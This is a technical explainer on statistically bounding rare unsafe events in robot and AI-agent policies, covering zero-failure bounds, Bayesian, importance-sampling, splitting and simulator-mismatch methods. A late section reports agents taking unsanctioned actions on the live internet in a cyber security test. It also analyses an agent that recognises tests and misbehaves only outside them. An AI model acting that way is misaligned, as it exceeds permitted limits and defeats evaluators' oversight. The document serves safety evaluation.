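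Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

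The argument has an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they operate. If a system receives only one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because flight software handles about ten inputs per second. Simulated rollouts have a similar advantage when the simulator runs much faster than the real warehouse.

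Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean rollouts, there is thus an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean. To be 95% sure of a million clean deliveries, the observer needs 19 million clean rollouts.

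They also ask how much other evidence can help. Suppose a development method has produced an adequate system in each of n projects. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (n+1)/(n+2), so after ten successes the next system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. They conclude that combining such evidence with tests increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

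Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noting that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks for failures is correct, then limit what evaluators can claim. If the warehouse software fails to recognize a certain kind of exit, billions of clean rollouts won't reveal the mistake. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because what evaluators can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

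### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior distribution for the exit probability p. The evaluators state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that p is at most some goal g. The method then uses the least favourable of all the priors that fit this statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out that prior for self-driving cars. Suppose the evaluators have prior confidence θ that p ≤ g, and want to claim p ≤ u, where u is larger than g. After n clean rollouts, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above u. The confidence in the claim is then at least

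θ(1−g)^n / [θ(1−g)^n + (1−θ)(1−u)^n].

For 95% confidence, this requires about

n = ln(19(1−θ)/θ)/(u−g).

For a limit of u = 0.000001 and a goal a hundred times smaller, the numbers are as follows.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean rollouts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 755,000 |
| 94% | 195,000 |

The zero-failure bound needs 3.0 million rollouts, so the prior saves rollouts only if the evaluators are more than about 50% confident in the goal. At 95% confidence they need no rollouts, since they already believe the claim. The saving is only as trustworthy as the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that evidence from a separate safety system, simple enough for engineers to verify, and from the record of similar systems. In the warehouse, the safety system could be a brake that engages at the edge of the mapped aisles.

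In the main example, a company wants to show that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, or at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. If the evaluators have 90% prior confidence that the cars' death rate is a hundred times lower than the human rate, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10% prior confidence they need 476 million. No number of miles without a death can support a bound below that hundred-times-lower rate, because the evaluators haven't specified how likely even lower rates are.

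Suppose the warehouse evaluators have 90% prior confidence in the goal and also state that p can't be below 10⁻¹⁵, the minimum that Zhao and colleagues use for deaths per mile. A single exit then raises the required number of rollouts from 755,000 to about 21 million, whereas the Clopper–Pearson method would need 4.7 million. After an exit, the least favourable prior is one under which a good robot almost never exits, so the exit is strong evidence that the robot is bad.

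Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that the log's level of detail also matters. They study a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If it never fails, distinguishing the two types does not change the number of clean runs needed. After one failure of known type, however, the confidence can drop to zero and stay there however many clean runs follow. This happens when the evaluators have set a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type, because under the least favourable prior a good monitor then never fails in the way they observed.

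If the log records only that a failure occurred, the same evaluators can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of clean runs. Less information makes the system look better, so Salako and Muhammad warn that claims from coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic. Few engineers would believe that a good monitor can fail in only one way, but the evaluators have to justify a minimum probability for each type of failure before they can rule that out. Warehouse evaluators should therefore record how the robot left the aisles as well as whether it did.

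Zhao and colleagues also ask whether clean runs of one version can count towards the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the evaluators are certain that the new version is at least as safe, those miles count in full. If they are 99% confident, they need another 19 million clean miles with the new version. At 80% they need 170 million, more than the 69 million that would be enough if they had a strong prior about the new version. An even longer record for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one, because it suggests that the old version is exceptionally safe, and it may then be most likely that the new one is not as good.

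### Importance sampling for exits

Importance sampling can also make exits common in the simulator and then correct for the change. Unlike in off-policy evaluation, the policy stays the same, and the evaluators change the simulator's random events, such as how often the wheels slip. The weight w therefore compares a rollout's probability under the normal settings with that under the altered ones. With X as the exit indicator, the estimate is

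(w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_nX_n)/n.

Suppose the robot leaves the aisles only if its wheels slip at three particular steps, each with probability 0.01. The exit probability is then 0.01³, or one in a million. The evaluators raise the slip probability at those steps to 0.5, so that one rollout in eight leaves the aisles. Each rollout that does so has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. In 1,000 rollouts they expect 125 exits, which give an estimate of 125 × 0.000008/1,000 = 0.000001, with a standard error of about 8%.

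*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule for how many rollouts are enough. The number is the variance of a single result divided by the product of p², δ and the square of the permitted relative error. To estimate p = 0.000001 to within half its value at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the rule requires 80 million rollouts with ordinary simulation and 560 with the altered simulator.

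If the evaluators sampled only rollouts that exit, in proportion to their normal probability, every weight would equal p, so a single rollout would give p exactly. They would have to know p already to do this, but they can use this ideal as a guide to which events to make more common.

The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* shows a smaller gain in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. With a particularly safe policy, 10,000 ordinary simulations produced only three collisions, so the standard error was 58% of the estimate. In a harder version of the task, 50,000 ordinary simulations produced 246 collisions, while 50,000 that started more often from dangerous altitudes and climb rates produced 939. The warehouse evaluators can't use this approach because their starting state is fixed, so they have to change what happens during each rollout.

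### The missed route

Suppose the robot can also leave through the loading dock when a group of people blocks the aisle. This has nothing to do with wheel slips and happens in nine runs per million, which raises the true exit probability from one to ten in a million. In 1,000 rollouts with extra slips, there is a 99% chance that the robot never exits through the dock. In that case, the evaluators report about one in a million with a standard error of about 8%, although the true figure is ten times as high.

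The estimator is still unbiased. In the other 1% of evaluations, a single exit through the dock can have a weight of nearly 8 and raise the estimate to as much as 0.008. But an evaluator who runs only one batch will almost certainly get the low figure and see nothing wrong in the batch.

The altered simulator also tests other routes to an exit less well than the ordinary simulator does. In normal operation, 97% of runs have no slip at the three steps, but with the extra slips, only about 125 of the 1,000 rollouts are free of slips there. If none of those 125 exits, the evaluators can bound the exit probability of such runs only at 2.4%, compared with 0.3% if none of 1,000 rollouts of the ordinary simulator exits.

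*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the usual checks can miss this error. In its example, a failure occurs when a normally distributed quantity is very high or very low, but the altered simulation favours only high values. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated from the sample is very likely to stay moderate.

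Another test used a problem with two separate failure regions. The simplest form of the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the sampling distribution automatically, found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. A version that could represent both regions performed well, but its users would have to know that there was more than one region.

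### When importance sampling can certify a limit

The evaluators can turn the estimate into a guarantee if they know the largest weight an exit could have. Suppose the slipperiness of the floor follows a bell curve, and the engineers can prove that the robot stays in the aisles unless the floor is at least five standard deviations more slippery than average. The evaluators shift the bell curve to centre it on this threshold. A floor x standard deviations above the original average then has weight e^(12.5−5x), which is at most about 0.0000037 for every x of 5 or more.

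Every result wX therefore lies between 0 and 0.0000037, and Hoeffding's inequality applies with that range. If every floor beyond the threshold causes an exit, p is 0.00000029. With 1,000 rollouts, the evaluators can expect a 95% upper limit of about 0.00000043. An ordinary simulator would need 7 million rollouts without an exit to reach the same limit. The guarantee depends on the engineers' proof being correct and the floor following the assumed bell curve.

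Arief and colleagues' Deep-PrAE is for cases where engineers can't describe the dangerous region themselves. It first learns a region that contains every possible exit, then estimates that region's probability by importance sampling. The estimate may be too high because the region may also include harmless conditions.

This works only if worse conditions can never make the robot safer. If a rollout stays in the aisles with a certain slipperiness and load, any rollout with a less slippery floor and a lighter load must stay in them too. Each simulation without an exit then rules out exits in a rectangle of conditions. A neural network learns a smoother boundary, which the algorithm moves until the region it bounds covers everything the rectangles don't rule out. The algorithm then finds the most likely point in each part of that region and samples around these points.

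In one experiment, a self-driving car followed a car whose driver accelerated and braked at random. Rectangles alone gave 5,644 sampling points, while the neural network needed 42. Deep-PrAE needed 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Arief and colleagues estimate that ordinary simulation would take 3.7 months.

They describe this driving problem as only close to satisfying the condition, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover it. The same doubt applies to the warehouse, where a heavier load might improve the robot's grip and an early slip might keep it from ever reaching an unmapped bay. The certificate describes how slowly the required number of simulations grows as failures become rarer, but it doesn't give a number for a particular system. To get one, the evaluators still need a limit on the weights.

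### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities unchanged and divides the way to an exit into stages. As *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains, a rare probability is a product of less rare ones:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(exit | level 5).

The levels could be distances from the edge of the mapped aisles. If the robot reaches each level from the previous one with probability 0.1, and exits from level 5 with the same probability, p is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The evaluators can estimate it as follows:

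1. Run 1,000 rollouts and save the simulator's state whenever one first reaches level 1. About 100 will.
2. Start 1,000 new rollouts from these saved states, with fresh random draws, and save the states of those that reach level 2.
3. Continue in the same way until the last stage, where success means an exit, and multiply the six fractions.

This takes 6,000 partial rollouts. If all saved states at a level have the same chance of reaching the next, the standard error is about 23% of p. Ordinary simulation would need 18.5 million rollouts for the same precision.

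Multiplying the Clopper–Pearson limits for the six stages gives a valid bound only if the rollouts at every stage are independent. With a sixth of δ for each stage, 100 successes in 1,000 give a limit of 12.5%, and the product is just under four in a million. But the rollouts from level 1 onwards share about 100 starting states, and by the last stage most of them may descend from a handful of the original rollouts. If most exits come from an unusual state that the first batch doesn't contain, later stages can't make up for its absence.

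Adaptive splitting chooses the levels during the run. In each round, the algorithm discards the rollout that stayed furthest from the edge of the safe region. It then copies one of the others and reruns the copy from the point where it first came closer to the edge than the discarded rollout did. With 100 rollouts, each round multiplies the estimated exit probability by 0.99, so an estimate of one in a million takes about 1,375 rounds.

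Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if each replacement is an independent draw from all rollouts that come closer than the discarded one. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) treats a wider class of algorithms. The estimate is unbiased with any finite number of rollouts, but a single estimate can still be far too low. In the problem with two failure regions, adaptive splitting underestimated the true value by 30% to 40%.

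Confidence intervals are harder to justify. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) shows that the estimate's distribution becomes normal as the number of rollouts maintained grows without limit. The usual normal interval is therefore exact only in that limit, even in the idealized case.

When the algorithm discards one rollout per round, the idealized case allows an exact confidence limit on p, because the number of rounds has a Poisson distribution with mean n ln(1/p), where n is the number of rollouts in play. After 1,375 rounds with n = 100, the 95% upper limit on p is about two in a million. In a real simulator, however, a copied rollout is not an independent draw, because it shares its past with the original. Without evidence that this dependence is negligible, the evaluators should present the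 result as an estimate.

### Searching for exits

Adversarial search looks for conditions that make the robot exit, without first estimating how common they are. It varies the slips, the load and the movements of people, and keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to the edge of the safe region.

A successful search gives the engineers a specific problem to fix and can also prove that p is too high. If the robot exits whenever its wheels slip at three particular steps, and those slips together have a probability of one in a million in the simulator, then p is at least one in a million. Adding the probabilities of several distinct exits gives a larger lower limit. An unsuccessful search gives no upper limit on p unless it has covered every possible rollout.

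In 2018, Uesato and colleagues combined search with importance sampling. Because a well-trained agent fails too rarely to give a search program much to learn from, they used weaker versions of the agent from earlier in training. They learned which situations made those versions fail, tested the final agent more often in similar situations, and reweighted the results to get an unbiased estimate of its failure rate. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, this method found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. The gain depends on the final agent failing in the same situations as its earlier versions. If training has removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the method can miss the new one.

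### Extrapolating from near misses

Evaluators can also use clean rollouts that came close to an exit. Suppose that in 10,000 clean rollouts, the robot came within 40 cm of the edge in 10% of runs, within 30 cm in 1%, and within 20 cm in 0.1%. Getting 10 cm closer is ten times rarer each time. If the pattern continues to the edge, the exit probability is 0.001%.

The rollouts contain no information about the last few centimetres, where the floor might slope or the sensors might lose the marking. If each of the last two steps made the event only three times rarer, p would be 0.00011, eleven times as high. The zero-failure bound of 0.0003 is above both values of p.

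Wu and Hilton compared extrapolation with importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a random input would lead a small language model to produce a particular rare output. The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the output and corrected for the search with importance weights. The extrapolation methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated it. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

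In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study risks that appear only when a model answers far more queries than its developers tested. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, which can be positive even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and use the trend to forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries. Such forecasts can help developers decide where to look for problems, but they don't give an upper bound that holds with a known error probability, because the trend may change beyond the tested range.

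### Using the methods together

| Method | Result | Is an upper limit on p valid with finitely many rollouts? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | Upper limit | Yes, if the rollouts are independent |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Minimum confidence in a limit | Yes, if the prior statements are justified |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | Only with a known maximum weight for every possible exit |
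| Deep-PrAE | Estimate that errs on the high side | Only if worse conditions never prevent an exit and the weights have a known maximum |
| Splitting | Estimate | Only in idealized cases |
| Adversarial search | Examples of exits, sometimes a lower limit | No |
| Extrapolation | Forecast | No |

A search is a sensible first step because evaluators can use the routes it finds to choose which events to make more common in importance sampling, or which levels to use in splitting. Engineers can also fix the worst problems before the evaluators measure p.

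The evaluators should also run a separate batch of ordinary rollouts to check for missed routes. If importance sampling gives an estimate of one in a million, 100,000 ordinary rollouts should contain 0.1 exits on average. The chance of two or more would be only about 0.5%, so seeing that many would be a strong sign that the estimate is too low. If there are no exits, the batch bounds p below 0.00003 at 95% confidence. This bound is thirty times the estimate, but it holds even if the search has missed routes out of the aisles.

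## Carrying the bound to the deployed system and reporting it

Every limit so far applies to the robot in the simulator. It also applies to the robot in the warehouse if the rollouts are independent, the starting states and disturbances follow the same distribution in both places, the exit detector misses no exits, and the policy and horizon stay the same. Vincent and colleagues admit that a simulator never matches reality exactly, so evaluators need to check each condition and work out how a small violation would affect the limit.

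### Checking the conditions

Dependence between rollouts is hard to detect from the exit indicators in a clean batch, because they are all zero, but it can show up in the returns. If 1,082 rollouts are independent, the correlation between each return and the next should be close to zero, and a value outside ±0.06 is suspicious. If every ten rollouts share one simulated floor, the evaluators can treat each group of ten as a single observation. They then have 108 clean groups instead of 1,082 clean rollouts, and the limit on the exit probability rises from 0.34% to 3.4%.

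The simulated robot always starts at the same spot with the same parcel, but the real one starts a few centimetres off, with parcels of different weights and in varying traffic. The evaluators can record real starts for a few weeks and sample the simulated starts from that record, so that the bound covers a typical delivery instead of a single starting state.

Including every warehouse condition in the simulator helps, even if the frequencies are wrong. If no condition is more than ten times as common in the warehouse as in the simulator, the real exit probability is at most ten times the simulated one. For example, if heavy forklift traffic occurs in 1% of rollouts but 10% of real runs, the limit rises from 0.34% to 3.4%. If the simulator leaves out a condition, no such multiplier exists.

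A quantity that stays fixed in the warehouse needs different treatment from one that varies between runs. Suppose the evaluators don't know how slippery the floor is, so each rollout draws one of ten levels at random. The robot exits in 3% of runs on the slipperiest floor and never on the others. Its average exit probability is 0.3%, below the limit of 0.34%. But if the warehouse has the slipperiest floor, the robot exits in 3% of all its runs there. The evaluators can account for this by testing each level separately. With 1,082 rollouts without an exit at each level, and a tenth of the error probability assigned to each, the limit is 0.55% at every level.

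The exit detector has to work on the real robot as well as in the simulator. In the simulator, the robot's position is known exactly, but a real robot with a position error of 20 cm can be outside the aisles while it is logged as inside. If the detector misses a fraction m of all exits, the evaluators must divide their limit by 1−m, so missing half of them doubles the limit. To check the detector, they can drive the robot out of the aisles on purpose. If the detector catches all of 299 such exits, it misses at most 1% of exits of that kind, at 95% confidence. They need to repeat the test for each kind of exit, including brief ones that begin and end between two readings.

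The threshold for an exit also has to be the same in deployment as in testing. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested policies for simulated robots and counted a run as a failure if it missed its goal or exceeded a budget for safety costs. For one walking-robot policy, tested under nine combinations of small disturbances, the upper bound on the failure probability averaged 3.2% with a budget of 100 and 37.6% with a budget of 50.

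To check that the policy hasn't changed, the evaluators can compare a checksum of the installed software with that of the tested version. This doesn't work if the vendor runs the policy on its own servers, which GS and colleagues consider common. In that case, the evaluators can save a thousand observations with the policy's responses and replay them before the robot goes into service. Settings around the policy also matter, such as how often it receives new readings and whether it keeps learning.

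The robot's body must also stay the same. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a movement one robot arm can make may be impossible for another. New wheels or a heavier battery would be reasons to test the warehouse robot again.

Finally, a limit for 68 steps doesn't cover a delivery of 300 steps. Multiplying it by 300/68 isn't valid either, because a longer run can reach states that no short run visits. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (2021), Bastani, Li and Xu trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart in runs of 200 steps, and it was usually safe in those runs. It performed very poorly when they ran it for 1,000 steps with added noise. One reason was that the cart travelled further than it ever had in training, and the policy's actions were erratic and unsafe at those positions.

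### How a small simulator error adds up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's distribution of next states is within 0.001 of the real one. This is very accurate, but over 68 steps it can add up to 0.068 to the exit probability:

1. Imagine a simulated robot and a real one that start together and follow the same policy. With suitably matched random draws, they reach the same next state with probability at least 0.999.
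2. At each step, the chance that they separate is therefore at most 0.001. By the union bound, the chance that they separate within 68 steps is at most 0.068.
3. As long as they stay together, one exits only if the other does. The real exit probability is therefore at most the simulated one plus 0.068.

The evaluators' limit of 0.0034 becomes 0.071, about twenty times as high.

A realistic error can come close to this worst case. Suppose that at each step a worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of waving the real robot into an unmapped bay, and that simulated workers never do this. Every simulated rollout could then stay in the aisles, however many were run, while the real robot would leave them in 6.6% of its runs (1−0.999⁶⁸).

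The same error does much less damage to the value estimate. If the two robots separate at step t, the rewards from then on are worth at most 0.9^t × 10, so the action-value changes by at most

0.001 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.09.

This raises the guaranteed error from 0.5 to 0.59. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough to estimate the policy's value but not its exit probability.

The simulator would have to be accurate to 0.0034/68 = 0.00005 per step for the mismatch to add no more than the original limit of 0.0034. If the mismatch consists of events that the simulator leaves out, they may occur at most once in 20,000 steps. To show this at 95% confidence, the evaluators would need about 60,000 steps of real driving without such an event, or roughly 880 real runs. But 880 real runs without an exit would limit the real exit probability to 0.0034 without a simulator. A simulator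 therefore saves real runs only if the evaluators have other evidence of its accuracy, such as measurements of the floor or well-tested physics.

If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, Vincent and colleagues correct for the mismatch by adding α to the upper limit. They leave the choice of α to the user and acknowledge that it may be difficult.

It also gives a formula for what happens without the correction. Suppose the robot exits with probability 0.001 in the simulator and 0.006 in the warehouse. With 1,082 rollouts at 97.5% confidence, the limit is below 0.006 if at most one rollout exits. This happens 71% of the time, so the guarantee holds in the warehouse only 29% of the time instead of the intended 97.5%.

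Evaluators can look for a mismatch by training a classifier to tell simulated runs from real ones. If it correctly classifies a fraction A of an equal mix of the two, their distributions differ by at least 2A−1 in total variation. For example, an accuracy of 53.4% implies a distance of at least 0.068. Accuracy no better than chance does not show that the simulator is good, because the classifier may have failed to detect a difference.

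### What the limit allows over many runs

After 1,000 clean rollouts, the 95% limit on the exit probability is about 0.003. A robot that exits exactly this often has only a 5% chance of 1,000 clean runs, and so a 95% chance of at least one exit in its next 1,000. In general, after n clean rollouts the 95% limit allows a chance of up to

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

that the next m runs contain an exit. For m = n/10, this is 26%. To bring it down to 5%, the evaluators need about 58 clean rollouts for every future run.

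Suppose the warehouse robot makes 200 deliveries a day from the packing station. A limit of 0.0034 per run allows an average of up to 0.68 exits a day and up to a 49% chance of at least one exit on any day. Fifty such robots could average 34 exits a day in total. A report that gives only the limit per run leaves the reader to calculate these figures.

For a fixed number of future runs, a direct prediction needs far fewer rollouts. Suppose the evaluators predict that the next 1,000 runs will all be clean, but only if 7,000 test rollouts were clean. The prediction fails only if all 7,000 test rollouts stay in the aisles and at least one of the next 1,000 runs does not. The probability of this is

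(1−p)^7,000 × [1 − (1−p)^1,000].

A robot that often leaves the safe region will probably fail the test, and one that almost never leaves it will probably also complete the next 1,000 runs safely. The probability of passing the test and then leaving the region during those runs is highest when p is around 0.00013, where it reaches 4.9%. A similar guarantee based on the limit on p would require 58,400 clean rollouts. Predicting the next 1,000 runs directly needs fewer rollouts because the error probability covers the test and those runs together, and because the prediction doesn't extend to later runs.

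Both calculations assume that real runs are independent, but runs on a floor that stays the same from day to day are not. In the earlier example with ten possible floors, nine warehouses out of ten would have no exits from the safe region, and the tenth would have about six a day.

### Published uses

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the 275 million miles without a death needed for a comparison with human drivers. Testing on real roads avoids the problem of an inaccurate simulator, but the roads would still have to resemble those the customers use, and the software couldn't change during the test.

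Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated robots. In one test, they defined failure as a walking robot's body leaving its normal range of heights. They calculated 1,000 upper limits, each from 100 new rollouts with an error probability of 0.2, and compared them with the failure rate in 10,000 other rollouts. At least 80% of the limits were correct, consistent with the chosen error probability. The robot never failed with the simulator's usual spread of starting positions, so they tripled the spread for this test. A low failure probability can therefore depend on how much the evaluators vary the starting states.

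They also tested their correction for simulator mismatch by calculating limits under one level of starting noise and checking them at other levels, with α set to 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. The limits had the promised reliability whenever the change in failure probability stayed within α. However, the "real" robot was another simulation, so the results confirm the formula but don't show how large α should be for an actual robot.

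Bastani and colleagues use clean rollouts while the robot is running. Their shield combines a learned policy with a backup policy that brings the robot to a safe stop. Before each action, the shield simulates one step of the learned policy followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy. If all 59 such simulations end safely, the robot takes the learned policy's action, and otherwise the backup policy takes over. By the zero-failure bound, 59 clean simulations limit the probability of an unsafe outcome to 5% at 95% confidence. (The paper prints 0.95 for both settings, but 59 simulations correspond to 0.05.)

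The shield starts each check from the robot's current state, so the evaluators don't have to guess where real runs will start. It still relies on a model of how the robot moves and how large the disturbances are.

A 5% limit at each step gives no useful limit over a run of 200 steps, because the union bound is 200 × 0.05 = 10, and a probability can't exceed 1. To get a 5% limit for the whole run at 95% confidence, each step can use only a 200th of the 5% limit and a 200th of the 5% chance that the bound is wrong. The shield then has to run about 33,000 simulations per step. The paper's proof for runs of unlimited length gives later steps smaller shares, and its formula requires 114 simulations for the first step and 18.5 million for the 200th. Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to run the same number of simulations at every step and accept a guarantee that covers only each step.

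In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, the shielded robots stayed safe in every run, even in environments where the learned policy alone did very badly. With 100 runs per environment, this limits the probability of an unsafe run to 3.0% at 95% confidence. On the pole-balancing task, the shield took 0.39 seconds per step, compared with about 57 seconds for an earlier method with the same per-step guarantee. The earlier method used simulations to estimate which states the robot could reach, so the number of simulations it needed grew with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted probability of an unsafe outcome. The Hoeffding and zero-failure bounds differ in the same way. The paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

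CORE-RL is a procedure for buyers who can run a policy but can't look inside it. GS and colleagues tested twelve policies, four on each of three simulated tasks, with 10,000 runs for every combination of policy and disturbance. A policy passes under a given disturbance if the upper limit on its failure probability is at most 5%. The limits for all the disturbances in a group hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

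They show how much a change in conditions can matter. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal without exceeding its safety budget. Without disturbances, only one of the four policies passed. That policy's results changed as follows.

| Disturbance | Observed failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Gaussian noise in the actions, level 0.10 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Uniform noise in the sensor readings, level 0.05 | 25.2% | 26.2% |
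| Gaussian noise in the sensor readings, level 0.05 | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| Gaussian noise in the sensor readings, level 0.10 | 67.4% | 68.5% |

The limit of 3.3% was correct for the test conditions but would have badly misled a buyer with noisier sensors. Another disturbance, which the paper calls adversarial, hardly affected this policy even at level 0.06. The Gaussian and uniform noise was scaled to the range of each reading, while the adversarial disturbance may have used an absolute scale, so equal levels may not mean equal disturbances. A report should therefore give noise in physical units, such as centimetres. A change in conditions can also make a policy safer. One policy for a simulated car failed in 12.4% of runs with a five-step delay in its actions, compared with 19.5% without the delay.

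Verdicts near the threshold depend partly on chance. Another car policy failed in 460 of 10,000 runs without disturbances and didn't pass, because its upper limit was 5.10%. With a small disturbance to its sensors, it failed in 443 runs and passed with a limit of 4.92%. Chance alone easily produces a difference of 17 failures, so these results don't show that the disturbance helped. Readers need the failure counts as well as the verdicts to judge this.

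The reward guarantees in CORE-RL show that a lower bound can become too loose to be useful when the assumed return range is too wide. In the goal-reaching task, one policy's average reward was about 22, and its Hoeffding lower bound was −278. The margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000. The same margin still left a useful bound for the walking robot, whose best policy earned nearly 2,900.

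The paper also calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to certify a 5% limit at 90% confidence. That number is for a single test condition, and certifying nine conditions together takes 88 runs for each. Adding runs when early results look promising, as the paper suggests, also requires one of the sequential methods described earlier. GS and colleagues say the procedure still needs to be tested in a real deployment.

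### Counting runs of AI agents

The same calculations apply to an AI agent that works on a computer. A rollout is one attempt at a task, and an exit is an action the evaluators have not permitted. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 122 runs in which agents based on several models attempted a cyber security challenge. In 10 runs, the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

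Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, and the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 13.5%. This limit applies to the average over the models in the test, and the rate for any one model could be far from it. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, 43 of the runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for other models. If those figures are right and each run used one model, the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one or two of the ten runs, and the other eight or nine runs used Mythos 5.

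| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 122 | 10 | 13.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 8 or 9 | 31% or 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 or 2 | 13% or 17% |
| Others | 44 | 0 | 6.6% |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about a fifth of its runs, well above the pooled limit of 13.5%, so that limit is much too low for an organisation that uses only this model. The 6.6% limit for the other models has the same weakness if it covers several models. Adding 1,000 clean runs of a harmless model would lower the pooled limit to about 1.5% without making Mythos 5 any safer.

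The rates can also hide differences between tasks. The technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes mentions two challenges, and the agents may have behaved differently on each. The rates don't carry over directly to ordinary use either, because the test of GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its classifiers against cyber misuse, and users who have those classifiers switched on are using a different system.

An agent based on a language model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. The software is the same, but evaluators observe a different policy from the one users get. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never exits in those. In the other 10%, and in all real use, it exits with probability q. Its exit probability in testing is then q/10. After 1,000 clean runs, evaluators can bound q/10 at 0.3%, so q can be as high as 3%. If the agent recognises every test, clean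 runs provide no bound on q.

More test runs of the same kind don't solve this problem. The evaluators can make the tests more realistic, for example by building them from tasks users have submitted, and check whether a classifier can tell the tests from real use. They can also count exits from the safe region in real use, under supervision and with permissions that limit the damage.

### A reporting checklist

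A useful report gives readers enough information to recalculate each bound and judge whether it applies to their own system. The table below gives invented results for the warehouse robot. The evaluators supplemented the simulation with 100 supervised runs in the real warehouse.

| Item | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version and checksum; no learning during use |
| Start | Packing station, one parcel, first action: turn into the main aisle |
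| Safe region | Mapped aisles, fixed before the first rollout; not certified free of people |
| Horizon and discount factor | 68 steps; 0.9 |
| Simulator | Version; list of what varies between rollouts and what it leaves out |
| Rollouts | 1,082 planned, 1,082 completed, none discarded, no earlier batches |
| Independence | New seed for each rollout; correlation between successive returns 0.01 |
| Exit detector | Caught 299 of 299 deliberate exits into unmapped bays; other kinds untested |
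| Value | Average return 6.5, within 0.5 of the action-value |
| Exits in the simulator | 0 of 1,082; exit probability at most 0.34% |
| Error probability | 0.05 for the two simulator bounds together |
| Costs outside the return | Injury and damage not included |
| Simulator mismatch | Not measured; an error of 0.001 per step would raise the exit limit to 7.1% and the value error to 0.59 |
| Real runs | 0 exits in 100; real exit probability at most 3.0%, with a separate error probability of 0.05 |
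| Exposure | 200 deliveries a day; the limit from the real runs allows an average of up to six exits a day |
| New test required after | Any change to the policy, robot, map, traffic or length of delivery |

The two exit limits differ by a factor of nine. The smaller one, 0.34%, applies to the warehouse only if the simulator is accurate, which nobody has measured. Until someone measures that accuracy, the summary should lead with the 3.0% from the real runs and present the 0.34% as a result about the simulator.
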